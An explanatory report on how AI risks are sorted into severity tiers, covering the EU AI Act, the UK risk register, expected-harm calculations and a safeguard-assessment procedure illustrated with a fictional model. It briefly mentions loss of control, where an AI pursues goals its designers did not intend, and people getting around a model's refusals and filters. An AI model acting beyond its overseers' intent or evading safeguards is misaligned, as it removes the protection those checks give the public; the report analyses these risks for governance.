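# Severity tiers for AI risks: why they are used, and how human rights, numbers affected and irreversibility are weighed with probability

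## What is a severity tier, and what is sorted into tiers?

A severity tier is one of a fixed set of levels into which a government or company sorts risks. Whoever sets the levels also decides in advance what each one requires, which may range from nothing at the lowest level to a warning label, a test, extra security or a ban at higher ones. Emergency planners use such levels for floods and pandemics. The best-known set for AI is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Several companies that build the most capable AI models also have their own tiers in their safety policies.

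Some of these schemes rank the tasks people give to AI, others rank how bad an accident or attack would be, and others rank the models themselves.

### Risk, severity and expected harm

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of its probability. A power cut across a whole country would be very severe but is improbable, while a typing error in an email is highly probable but hardly severe.

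Nothing in the definition fixes how to combine the two. The most familiar method is to calculate expected harm, which means multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the size of the harm and adding up the results:

Expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome and h is the harm it would do. Suppose that over one year an AI system has a 10% chance of injuring 500 people and a 0.1% chance of injuring 50,000:

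(0.10 × 500) + (0.001 × 50,000) = 50 + 50 = 100 expected injuries

The fairly common mishap and the rare disaster contribute equally, and a reader who sees only the total of 100 cannot tell them apart.

Severity has several factors, and the terms for them can mislead. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the UN's principles for business, lists three: "scale", "scope" and irremediability. "Scale" here means how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it, and "scope" means how many people suffer it. Most other writers use "scale" for numbers or spread. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to risks that spread "at scale", and the UN guide itself uses the everyday sense when it mentions violations "on a large scale".

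From here on, this report uses plainer terms to avoid confusion. Gravity is how serious the harm is for each person. Number affected is how many people suffer it. Irreversibility is the degree to which restoring the earlier situation would be impossible, very costly or slow. "Scale" refers only to a graded set of ratings, such as one from minor to catastrophic.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

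The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before releasing them.

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is roughly a finished product built around a model, with an interface and usually other components. The European Commission applies the same distinction to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and usually has an interface, so it will count as a system.

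Systemic risk is a category that applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65) it has three elements:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
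- It must be able to spread widely through the value chain, the sequence of firms that build on the model and sell the results.

*Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes among its examples of risks. It links the size of the risk to a model's capabilities and reach.

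Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible yet uncertain legal category and so builds the uncertainty into the law. The wording gives him some support. "Significant" has no numerical threshold, and the standard for "most advanced" changes over time. A model that led the field in 2024 may trail it badly in 2026, although its abilities, and whatever harm they make possible, have not shrunk. A flexible definition does have a practical advantage, since lawmakers could not list in 2024 every danger that later models would bring.

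### Levels of use

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows a pyramid of four risk levels for AI systems. A system's level depends mainly on the purpose for which someone supplies or uses it.

The top tier contains the nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier is high-risk uses, which are lawful but carry heavy duties. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The third tier is limited-risk uses, where the main duty is openness. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), chatbots have to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes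 need a label. The lowest tier, minimal risk, covers everything else, such as spam filters, and carries no special duties.

The level assigned to emotion recognition depends on how it is used. An employer who uses it on staff breaks the law, but many other uses fall into the high-risk level.

The bans on the first eight practices have applied since February 2025, and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

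### Levels of outcome

A different kind of scheme ranks possible events. The British government publishes a National Risk Register, a list of the emergencies it plans for, and gives each an impact score from 1 to 5. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* lists the five scores as minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Among natural hazards, officials rated British earthquakes as minor, wildfires as limited, storms as moderate, coastal flooding as significant and a pandemic as catastrophic.

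Assessors score probability on a separate axis. They estimate the chance that a reasonable worst case of each emergency will occur at least once in the period under study, then place that chance in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the impact scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the harm, and a score of 4 is much more than twice as bad as a score of 2.

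Because severity and likelihood are rated separately, two emergencies can be equally severe but differ greatly in likelihood. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a future pandemic as catastrophic, assuming that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, and gives it a likelihood of 5–25%. It also rates a national power outage as catastrophic, since the failure could spread to water and communications, but gives it a low likelihood.

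The AI Act measures outcomes more crudely, with a single threshold. An event involving an AI system counts as a "serious incident" if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not distinguish between one death and ten thousand.

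### Levels of model

The remaining kind of tier ranks models by what they can do, or by a stand-in for that. The AI Act has two such tiers, general-purpose models and general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its stand-in is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single step, such as one multiplication.

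The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough threshold for general-purpose models, provided the model can also generate language, images or video. Developers use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large body of data. The Commission accepts that the threshold will misclassify some models.

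The compute threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A model can also enter the upper level if evaluations reveal such capabilities or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

A developer can challenge this presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not match the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. Otherwise the developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

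Compute is a rough sign of a model's capability, which is itself a rough sign of how much damage the model could do or help someone do. Company policies tend to base their thresholds on capability rather than compute, such as whether a model could give real help to a person building a biological weapon. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to tiers for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

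### One model, three ratings

Heron is a fictional general-purpose model. Its developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold, and does not dispute the presumption. Three organisations build products on it. The outcome column below shows how one bad outcome for each product rates on the British scale, regardless of its probability.

| Product built on Heron | Level of use | A bad outcome, and its level | Level of model |
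|---|---|---|---|
| A museum's tool for sorting old photographs by subject | Minimal risk | Staff misfile some pictures: minor | Systemic risk |
| A recruiter's tool for ranking CVs | High risk | Qualified applicants lose interviews: minor, next to a national emergency | Systemic risk |
| A chatbot open to the public | Limited risk | A user gets help in making a pathogen and starts a pandemic: catastrophic | Systemic risk |

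The chatbot's ordinary purpose puts it near the bottom of the pyramid, where the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, yet it has the worst outcome in the table. The pyramid is poorly suited to identifying that danger because the danger comes from what Heron can do, whatever product it is in. EU lawmakers therefore gave models a separate set of duties. According to a passage of the preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties apply in addition to those for systems, so Heron's developer and the recruiter can both have obligations arising from the same tool.

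The CV tool shows a weakness in the outcome scale. Planners built the scale for national emergencies, so a lost job barely counts on it. But the loss may be grave for the applicant, and the number of people affected could be large if thousands of employers use the same tool.

The ratings can also differ in the other direction. A small program that only scores CVs is a high-risk use under the Act, but it has no model rating because it is not a general-purpose model. Calling an AI "high risk" therefore tells readers very little unless they know whether the rating applies to a use, an outcome or a model.

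### Risk before and after safeguards

Any of these ratings can describe either unmitigated risk, which is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards in place, or residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are working.

Suppose experts put the chance that someone uses an unprotected Heron to cause a pandemic at 1% a year. The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and watches for suspicious accounts, and the experts lower their estimate to 0.05%. The residual risk is a twentieth of the unmitigated risk. The severity is unchanged, because a pandemic that did occur would be as catastrophic as before. Other safeguards reduce severity rather than probability. For example, a stock of vaccines does little to prevent an attack but may greatly reduce the number of people affected.

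The United Nations guide similarly distinguishes mitigating a risk, which means making the harm less likely, from mitigating an impact, which means reducing the extent of the harm. In the guide, "residual impact" is the part of a harm that remains after mitigation and that the company must then remedy. It differs from residual risk, which concerns harm that may never happen.

The distinction can decide whether a product is legal. The newest of the Act's nine bans, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market a system intended for that purpose, whatever safeguards it has. Other systems are banned only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate measures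 to prevent it and to correct misuse. Those measures might include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. If two image generators have the same unmitigated risk but only one has adequate safeguards, that one can be sold while the other is banned and falls in the top level of the pyramid.

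## Why sort risks into tiers instead of multiplying probability by impact?

Expected harm, which is probability multiplied by impact, reduces a long list of possible accidents to one figure. A government that wants to save as many lives as possible can compare the figures for roads and hospitals and spend money where it reduces expected harm the most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated probability-weighted averages like this since the 17th century but began to call them "risk" only much later. The Reactor Safety Study, an influential American report of 1975 on accidents at nuclear power plants, brought that usage into risk analysis, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many fields.

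The case for tiers rests partly on what multiplying probability by impact leaves out and partly on how companies behave once money is at stake. Defenders of expected harm have good replies to some of these arguments.

### Equal totals, different risks

Suppose one technology kills exactly 10 people every year. Another has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise kills nobody.

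1 × 10 = 10 expected deaths a year

0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

A government that permits the first technology knows how many people will die, can compensate their families and can learn from each death how to prevent the next. Over a century, the second technology has a 99.9% chance of causing no deaths and a 0.1% chance of killing as many people as live in a large city.

Two American risk analysts who worked on nuclear safety, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They preferred "probability and consequence". In their account, a risk analysis has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers for each scenario form a triplet:

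(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)

Here s is a description of the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets. For the AI system in the previous section's expected-injury calculation, the set has two triplets, (common mishap, 0.10, 500) and (rare disaster, 0.001, 50,000).

To graph the set, an analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. If the two events cannot both happen in the same year, the chance of 50,000 or more injuries is 0.1% and the chance of 500 or more is 10.1%. Plotting these points gives a "risk curve". Expected harm is only the mean of that curve, and Kaplan and Garrick insist that the curve itself is the risk.

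The curves for the two technologies above cross, because the first is more likely to kill at least 10 people and the second is more likely to kill at least 11. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that it is hard to say which risk is bigger when curves differ like this. An analyst can rank them by giving each level of damage a value and averaging, but this discards a great deal of information. Kaplan and Garrick would rather show the decision-maker both curves and ask whether the preferred one is worth its extra cost.

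A well-known gap in Kaplan and Garrick's method is that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They address this by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence is that nothing in this category has happened yet, which is informative for a type of reactor that has run for decades but not very informative for an AI model released last month.

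### Counting a catastrophe as worse

A defender of expected harm can accept all this and reply that the harm was measured wrongly. The formula doesn't require a million deaths to be exactly 100,000 times as bad as 10. If losing a city is worse than that, the analyst should enter a larger number for the harm and multiply by the probability as usual.

One way to do so is to raise the number of deaths, N, to a power α that is greater than 1. With α = 1.2 the two technologies are no longer level:

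1 × 10^1.2 ≈ 16

0.00001 × 1,000,000^1.2 ≈ 158

The rare disaster now counts as ten times worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for this general kind of weighting. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports his comparison of three problems that each cause 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and a certainty of 200 deaths. Sunstein would address the one-in-a-million risk first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

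Another reason to weight the most severe risks by more than their death toll is that human extinction would also prevent future generations from living. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. A plain count of deaths leaves out future generations, so it makes the loss of everyone only ten times as bad as the loss of one person in ten.

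The example of equal products shows a flaw in counting all deaths equally and publishing only the total, not in expected harm itself. But someone has to choose α, and the result is very sensitive to the choice. At 1.1 the rare disaster is about three times as bad as the yearly deaths, and at 1.5 it is more than 300 times as bad. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) reviews the empirical evidence and finds too little justification for any formula based on the number of deaths alone, partly because accidents also signal future trouble.

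Public opinion does not supply the missing number. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from surveys in which people chose between risks to others. In thirteen, people tended to accept the more catastrophic option, in three they tended to avoid it, and three were mixed. In the best-known of these studies, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78% of participants preferred a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die to the certainty that 400 would. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain outcome.

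These answers deserve limited weight because the choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and a change of wording reversed the majority's preference. Sunstein himself treats people's neglect of rare disasters as a mistake that policy should correct.

Whether deaths are worse when they happen together also depends on context. The American president and vice-president do not fly together. If every flight had a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing, separate flights would roughly double the chance of losing at least one of them, but would cut the chance of losing both from one in a thousand to one in a million. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. He thought they should all board the same one, because that nearly removes the chance that any of them will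 be left grieving for the others. No single exponent on the number of deaths can account for both choices.

### When the probability is a guess

Engineers can count how often a familiar type of pump has failed, but nobody has a comparable record of people using AI models to start epidemics. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance that someone uses Heron, the fictional model from the previous section, in an attack that kills 100,000 people.

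| Expert's estimate | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

The experts' probability estimates differ a hundredfold, so multiplying them by impact gives results that differ by just as much. The experts agree about the severity, however, so their disagreement would not change a rating of severity alone. Rating severity separately loses this advantage if the tiers themselves depend on expected harm, because the three estimates could then put Heron in three different tiers.

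Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that uncertain probabilities need no special treatment. He takes a probability to be a person's degree of belief, so a planner who trusts the three experts equally can average their estimates, which gives 0.37%, or 370 expected deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick similarly hold that probability is the only thing to use when data are scarce. They would draw a family of curves instead of one, so that a reader could see, for example, how often an accident of a given size might happen at the 90% confidence level.

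Both replies are sound in theory, and the calculation always gives a result, but that result may rest on very little evidence. If the planner gives the most worried expert a weight of 10% and the others 45% each, the total drops from 370 to about 150, and no existing record could show which weights are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the theory that rational people maximise expected value: imprecise probabilities, unbounded value, incommensurable goods and aversion to risk.

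Severity can be just as hard to estimate. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals or takes actions that its designers or users did not intend. Caputo and colleagues consider the severity difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

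Older industries often deal with such doubts by leaving a safety margin. Builders commonly make a bridge strong enough for two or three times the greatest load they expect, and food regulators have traditionally set the limit for people at a hundredth of the highest dose that caused no observable harm in animals. These margins protect against dangers nobody has thought of as well as those whose probability is known.

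### Harms without a common unit

An analyst needs to express harms in the same unit to add them together. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, explains that the unit of risk depends on how the analyst measures the consequences, and that engineers often choose money, which gives a risk in euros per year. Money is a reasonable unit for property damage, such as flooded warehouses.

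Heron's possible harms are more varied. Suppose its expected harm for a year is 2 deaths, €50 million in financial losses and 10,000 job applicants whom a recruiter's tool unfairly rejects. At €3 million per death and €1,000 per rejection, the total is €66 million. At €10,000 per rejection, it is €156 million, even though the model is the same. A reader who sees only the total can't tell which price the analyst used.

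Kaplan and Garrick avoid this by keeping different kinds of damage separate. For example, their table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel gives the probability that at least a certain number of people would receive at least a certain dose of radiation. In this report's terms, the dose corresponds to the gravity of the harm and the number of people to the number affected, and the table does not combine them.

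Harm to rights is even harder to quantify. Caputo and colleagues think that damage to fundamental rights, or to the information people rely on, may be inherently qualitative. Probability is also hard to apply to rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate the right. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. If only chances above some limit count, the limit needs a justification, and Nozick found none in a tradition that regards the theft of a single penny as a violation. A scheme that respects rights therefore still has to take probability into account.

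Tiers also require comparisons of this kind. Putting a hundred deaths and the unlawful surveillance of a whole city in the same tier is a comparison, though a rougher one. The roughness may help, because people who would never agree on a numerical value for the harm of surveillance might agree that it belongs with the most serious harms.

### Who bears the harm

The expected total harm also doesn't show how the risk is divided among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so minimising expected deaths means exposing the one person. Many people would find that unfair, particularly if that person never agreed to it.

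Consent and benefit matter for the same reason. Drivers endanger each other, but each gains from the same freedom to drive. An AI developer earns the revenue from its model, while the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would include people who had never used the model.

Fairness can conflict with the wish to avoid catastrophes. Suppose one policy is certain to kill a named person out of two, while another gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies cause one expected death. The second shares the danger equally, but it brings a 25% chance that both people die. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, proved in 1980 that this conflict is general. His proof assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They extend it to linked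 risks. The risks from a general-purpose model are more likely to be linked, since a single fault in Heron could affect every product built on it.

This argument supports keeping more information, but a tier can lose that information as easily as a total can. A rating of "Level 3" doesn't show who would suffer, and the distribution of harm affects the rating only if the tiers' designers make it a criterion.

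### Six classes of risk

A German scheme from the 1990s does include such criteria. In WBGU's *World in Transition* (1998), the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a body of scientists who advise the federal government, proposed to classify global environmental risks first and then to match each class with suitable strategies. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, two German social scientists, developed the scheme further. Their article *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002) has nine criteria. Two are the probability and the extent of the damage. The other seven are:

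- how uncertain the estimates are
- how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistence, or how long the damage lasts
- reversibility
- how long the damage takes to appear
- unfairness, where some people enjoy the benefits and others bear the risk
- how much conflict and protest the risk is likely to provoke

These criteria could combine in a huge number of ways. In the earlier *Prometheus unbound*, which used eight of them, Klinke and Renn note that some criteria are closely linked and that many combinations have few real examples or none. They sort risks into six classes, according to which criteria reach an extreme. WBGU's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000) covers the same six. The names come from Greek legend: a sword hung by a hair above Damocles, a Cyclops had one eye and so an incomplete view, and Cassandra's true prophecies went unheeded.

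| Class | Pattern | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very severe but improbable, and experts know both fairly well | Nuclear accident, dam failure | Make the possible disaster smaller |
| Cyclops | Severe, with an unknown probability | Volcanic eruption | Investigate the probability and prepare for surprises |
| Pythia | Severity and probability both uncertain | Some uses of genetic engineering | Take precautions and do more research |
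| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible damage, often with causes that are only suspected | Long-lived organic pollutants | Find substitutes and contain the source |
| Cassandra | Severe and probable, but long delayed | Climate change | Build awareness and long-term commitment |
| Medusa | Minor according to experts, but widely feared | Electromagnetic fields | Inform people and involve them in decisions |

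The six classes are kinds of risk and are not ranked by severity, so they are not tiers in the usual sense. Like tiers, though, they link each category to a response. WBGU also has a separate ranking of risks as normal, intermediate or prohibited, and for normal risks it accepts an ordinary weighing of probability, damage and benefit. Expected harm is therefore still used where damage is limited and estimates are good.

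The scheme is older than general-purpose AI, but its distinctions still apply. An AI-assisted epidemic resembles a Cyclops risk, because scientists know roughly what epidemics do but can only guess how likely this one is. Loss of control seems closer to a Pythia risk, in which both the probability and the extent of the harm are uncertain. Two such risks could have the same calculated expected harm and still call for different action, which a single figure would not show.

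An expected-harm calculation can include persistence and delay. If a pollutant poisons people for a century, the analyst should count a century of poisonings. Anyone who counts lasting damage in full and then adds points for persistence has counted it twice. Irreversibility is harder to include, because a step that nobody can undo also removes the chance to act on later knowledge.

### Deciding before the pressure arrives

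The last argument is that the people who use the estimates may have a stake in the decision. Suppose Heron's developer has spent a billion dollars on a successor, a rival released a similar model last week, and an internal assessment puts the successor's expected harm at 12 deaths a year. If the company has never set a limit on expected harm, its managers have a strong incentive to decide that 12 is tolerable. They might also ask for a second assessment, and because estimates can differ a hundredfold, they could easily find an expert who puts the figure at 9.

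If the company had announced a year earlier that anything above 10 requires extra safeguards, the managers would have to add them or break a public promise. Caputo and colleagues see this as a central purpose of tiers, because a developer using them must define unacceptable levels in advance and commit to a response. They expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most advanced systems, which also carry the most risk.

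The argument is persuasive, but it supports fixed limits more than categories. A company that promises to stop at 10 expected deaths is as firmly committed as one that promises to stop at level 3. A fixed limit also doesn't protect anyone if the developer skews its test results or rewrites the policy. Caputo and colleagues accept that outside auditors and government mandates would make this less likely but wouldn't end it.

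The memo describes two ways to attach responses to tiers. Under a "risk budget", the developer estimates how much each safeguard would lower the risk and what it would cost, then chooses any combination that brings the model's risk below the limit. This rewards cheap and effective safeguards, but it needs numbers that are often missing. Alternatively, a regulator can prescribe certain safeguards for each tier, such as protection against theft of the model, whatever they cost. The memo suggests that this may work better while the science of safeguards is young, or where regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against safety.

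### What tiers throw away

Tiers replace a detailed estimate with a coarse one. If one tier runs from 10 to 100 expected deaths a year, a model expected to cause 11 is treated the same as one expected to cause 99, but differently from one expected to cause 9. The EU's compute threshold has the same effect. A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP used only 2% more compute than one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴, but the law presumes high-impact capabilities in the larger one alone.

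Limits that treat severity and probability separately can also permit activities with very different expected harm. For example, a rule might permit a factory if, for every number n, the yearly chance of killing n or more people is no higher than 0.01 ÷ n. This rule would permit both a factory with a 1% yearly chance of killing exactly one person and a factory exactly on the limit for every number from 1 to 1,000, even though the second would be expected to kill far more people per year.

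First factory: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

Second factory: 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 expected deaths a year

Both are barely acceptable under the rule, although the second kills seven and a half times as many people on average. Grids that combine probability and severity ratings can introduce further errors.

Words describe risk even less precisely than bands of numbers do. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell observes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, such as a "small" risk. Two readers may attach very different numbers to "small".

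An organisation can avoid some of this loss by publishing both the estimate and the tier. Sharp cutoffs are harder to avoid, because a company either releases a model or holds it back. It eventually has to turn a continuous estimate into a yes or a no, whichever method produced the estimate, so it must decide where to set the cutoff and how much margin to leave.

### Numbers first, then scenarios, then capabilities

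Caputo and colleagues combine the two approaches by defining risk tiers as categories based on expected harm. They illustrate the tiers with a grid of likelihood and severity. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For relatively insignificant harm, an 85% chance might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable.

The memo recommends numerical estimates wherever the evidence allows, as in nuclear safety and aviation. Such an estimate describes the danger a system poses in the world, whereas a capability test shows only that the system can do something harmful. It also shows whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. The memo identifies cybersecurity as the best candidate for numerical estimates because the field has established methods, a record of past attacks, and organisations that already report incidents. According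 to the memo, minor AI-assisted attacks will also probably come before major ones, providing further evidence.

For risks that are hard to quantify, the memo uses scenarios. Experts describe a set of representative harmful events, with the full event as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. In an invented example, the tiers for damage to the information environment might start with a few convincing fake news sites and end with voters across a country unable to find out who won an election. Where even scenarios are impossible, the memo bases the tiers on capabilities. It says most current practice relies on capability tests because they are fairly simple to run, but warns that they can miss risks when a model's abilities are uneven, and that they show only the minimum a model can do.

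Because the tiers have sharp cutoffs, the memo proposes a safety margin to keep borderline models from being placed in too low a tier. The margin should grow with the likely measurement error and be larger in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more damage. Developers should also repeat the classification, from forecasts before training through to checks after release. An unchanged model may still move up a tier if, for example, someone discovers a new way around its safeguards.

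These recommendations come from a discussion among experts. The memo cites no trial in which tiers led to better decisions than published estimates did, and it does not say how a society should choose the limits.

Kaplan and Garrick would object to a fixed limit. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person takes a risk only for the benefit that comes with it. A large risk may be worth taking for a large benefit, but even a small one is unacceptable if a safer option offers the same benefit. On this view, a tier that ignores benefits will sometimes block a model that would have prevented more deaths than it caused.

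Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count, but they would focus on harm until measurement improves, because a particular model's benefits, such as its contribution to a future cancer treatment, are even harder to predict than its harms. This is defensible for an epidemic or a lasting loss of control, where few plausible benefits would outweigh the harm. The case is much weaker for moderate risks, where delaying a medical tool could kill more people than the tool itself endangers.

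## What does it mean for a risk to be unacceptable without safeguards?

Many AI safety policies have an unacceptable-without-safeguards tier. A model in this tier would be too dangerous to release as it stands, but the developer may release it after adding good enough safeguards. Similarly, many towns tolerate a chlorine plant that has valves, alarms and containment, though few people would agree to live beside one without them.

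*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out a detailed public version of the idea for models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts chosen by the European Commission, led the drafting. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act's duties bind them either way. According to the Commission, signatories can show that they meet those duties by following the Code, which is less work than proving it by other means.

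### From the bare model to a decision

The procedure has five steps:

1. Test the model without its safeguards. Evaluators use a version with few or no protections and try hard to draw out everything it can do. If they tested only the finished product, they might measure how often it refuses and miss what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.
2. Compare the results with the tiers. The developer has to define these in advance and describe, at least in outline, the safeguards that each would require.
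3. Add those safeguards. They might include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, limiting access to vetted users and protecting the model against theft.
4. Assess the risk again with the safeguards working, and allow a safety margin for error.
5. Proceed only if the residual risk is acceptable. Otherwise, return to step 3 or stop.

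Under the Code, the fourth step is a complete reassessment that starts with a new search for risks, partly because safeguards can have side effects. For example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Signatories must complete the full procedure at least once before they put a model on the market, and run lighter tests at other points, such as when training passes a certain amount of compute.

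For Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, experts put the yearly chance that someone uses it to cause a pandemic at 1% without safeguards and 0.05% with them. If Heron's developer has already decided to accept a chance of no more than 0.1%, it can't release the unprotected model, which carries ten times that risk. If the developer ignored the possibility of error, it would release the protected model, since that carries half the permitted risk.

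But the estimate of 0.05% assumes that the safeguards work all year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, at the start of the year, someone publishes a way around them that leaves Heron unprotected until the end of it:

(0.9 × 0.05%) + (0.1 × 1%) = 0.045% + 0.1% = 0.145%

The risk is now over the limit, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the safeguards fail. Better filters would hardly help. Even if they cut the risk to 0.01% while they were working, the total would still be about 0.109%. The developer would do better to shorten the failure. If its staff could find and close the gap within a month, Heron would be unprotected for only a twelfth of the year:

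(0.9 × 0.05%) + 0.1 × (1/12 × 1% + 11/12 × 0.05%) ≈ 0.058%

This is under the limit again, so the developer could proceed if it trusted the estimates.

### How large a margin?

A figure of 0.058% allows for the true risk to be up to about 1.7 times the estimate. That margin would be reasonable if experts could estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic to within 50%, but it is too small if their estimates differ a hundredfold, as in the previous section's example.

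Samwald and colleagues require a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk, but they do not set a figure. The margin must account for three kinds of doubt. The danger may change, for instance because a model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the evaluators failed to draw out the model's full abilities. People may also get around the safeguards or switch them off, as in the Heron calculation.

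Developers can also apply a margin to a test score. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills. If the developer's earlier tests underestimated its models by up to 8 points, it might treat any score above 50% as reaching the tier. The Code mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as a factor to consider, so a company with good records could base its margin on them. A new company, or one facing a new kind of risk, would have to guess because it would have no such records.

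Before they market a model, signatories must explain their margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe how the company made its decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full abilities. This comparison shows how heavily the company relies on its safeguards. If two models each have a residual risk of 0.05%, but one would pose a risk of 0.06% without safeguards and the other 1%, a failure of the safeguards would matter far more for the second model.

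### How this differs from a ban

The word "unacceptable" can be confusing because the Commission also uses it for the top level of the AI Act's pyramid, which contains the banned uses. A company cannot make a prohibited social scoring scheme lawful by adding filters or hiring monitors. In the Code, by contrast, finding a model's risk unacceptable leads to more safeguards and another assessment.

A flat ban is much easier to enforce than a conditional tier. An inspector who finds an employer using emotion recognition software to detect boredom in office staff does not have to estimate a probability or test a safeguard. A conditional tier depends on a series of measurements, most of them made by the developer, and a mistake in any of them can allow a dangerous model to be released.

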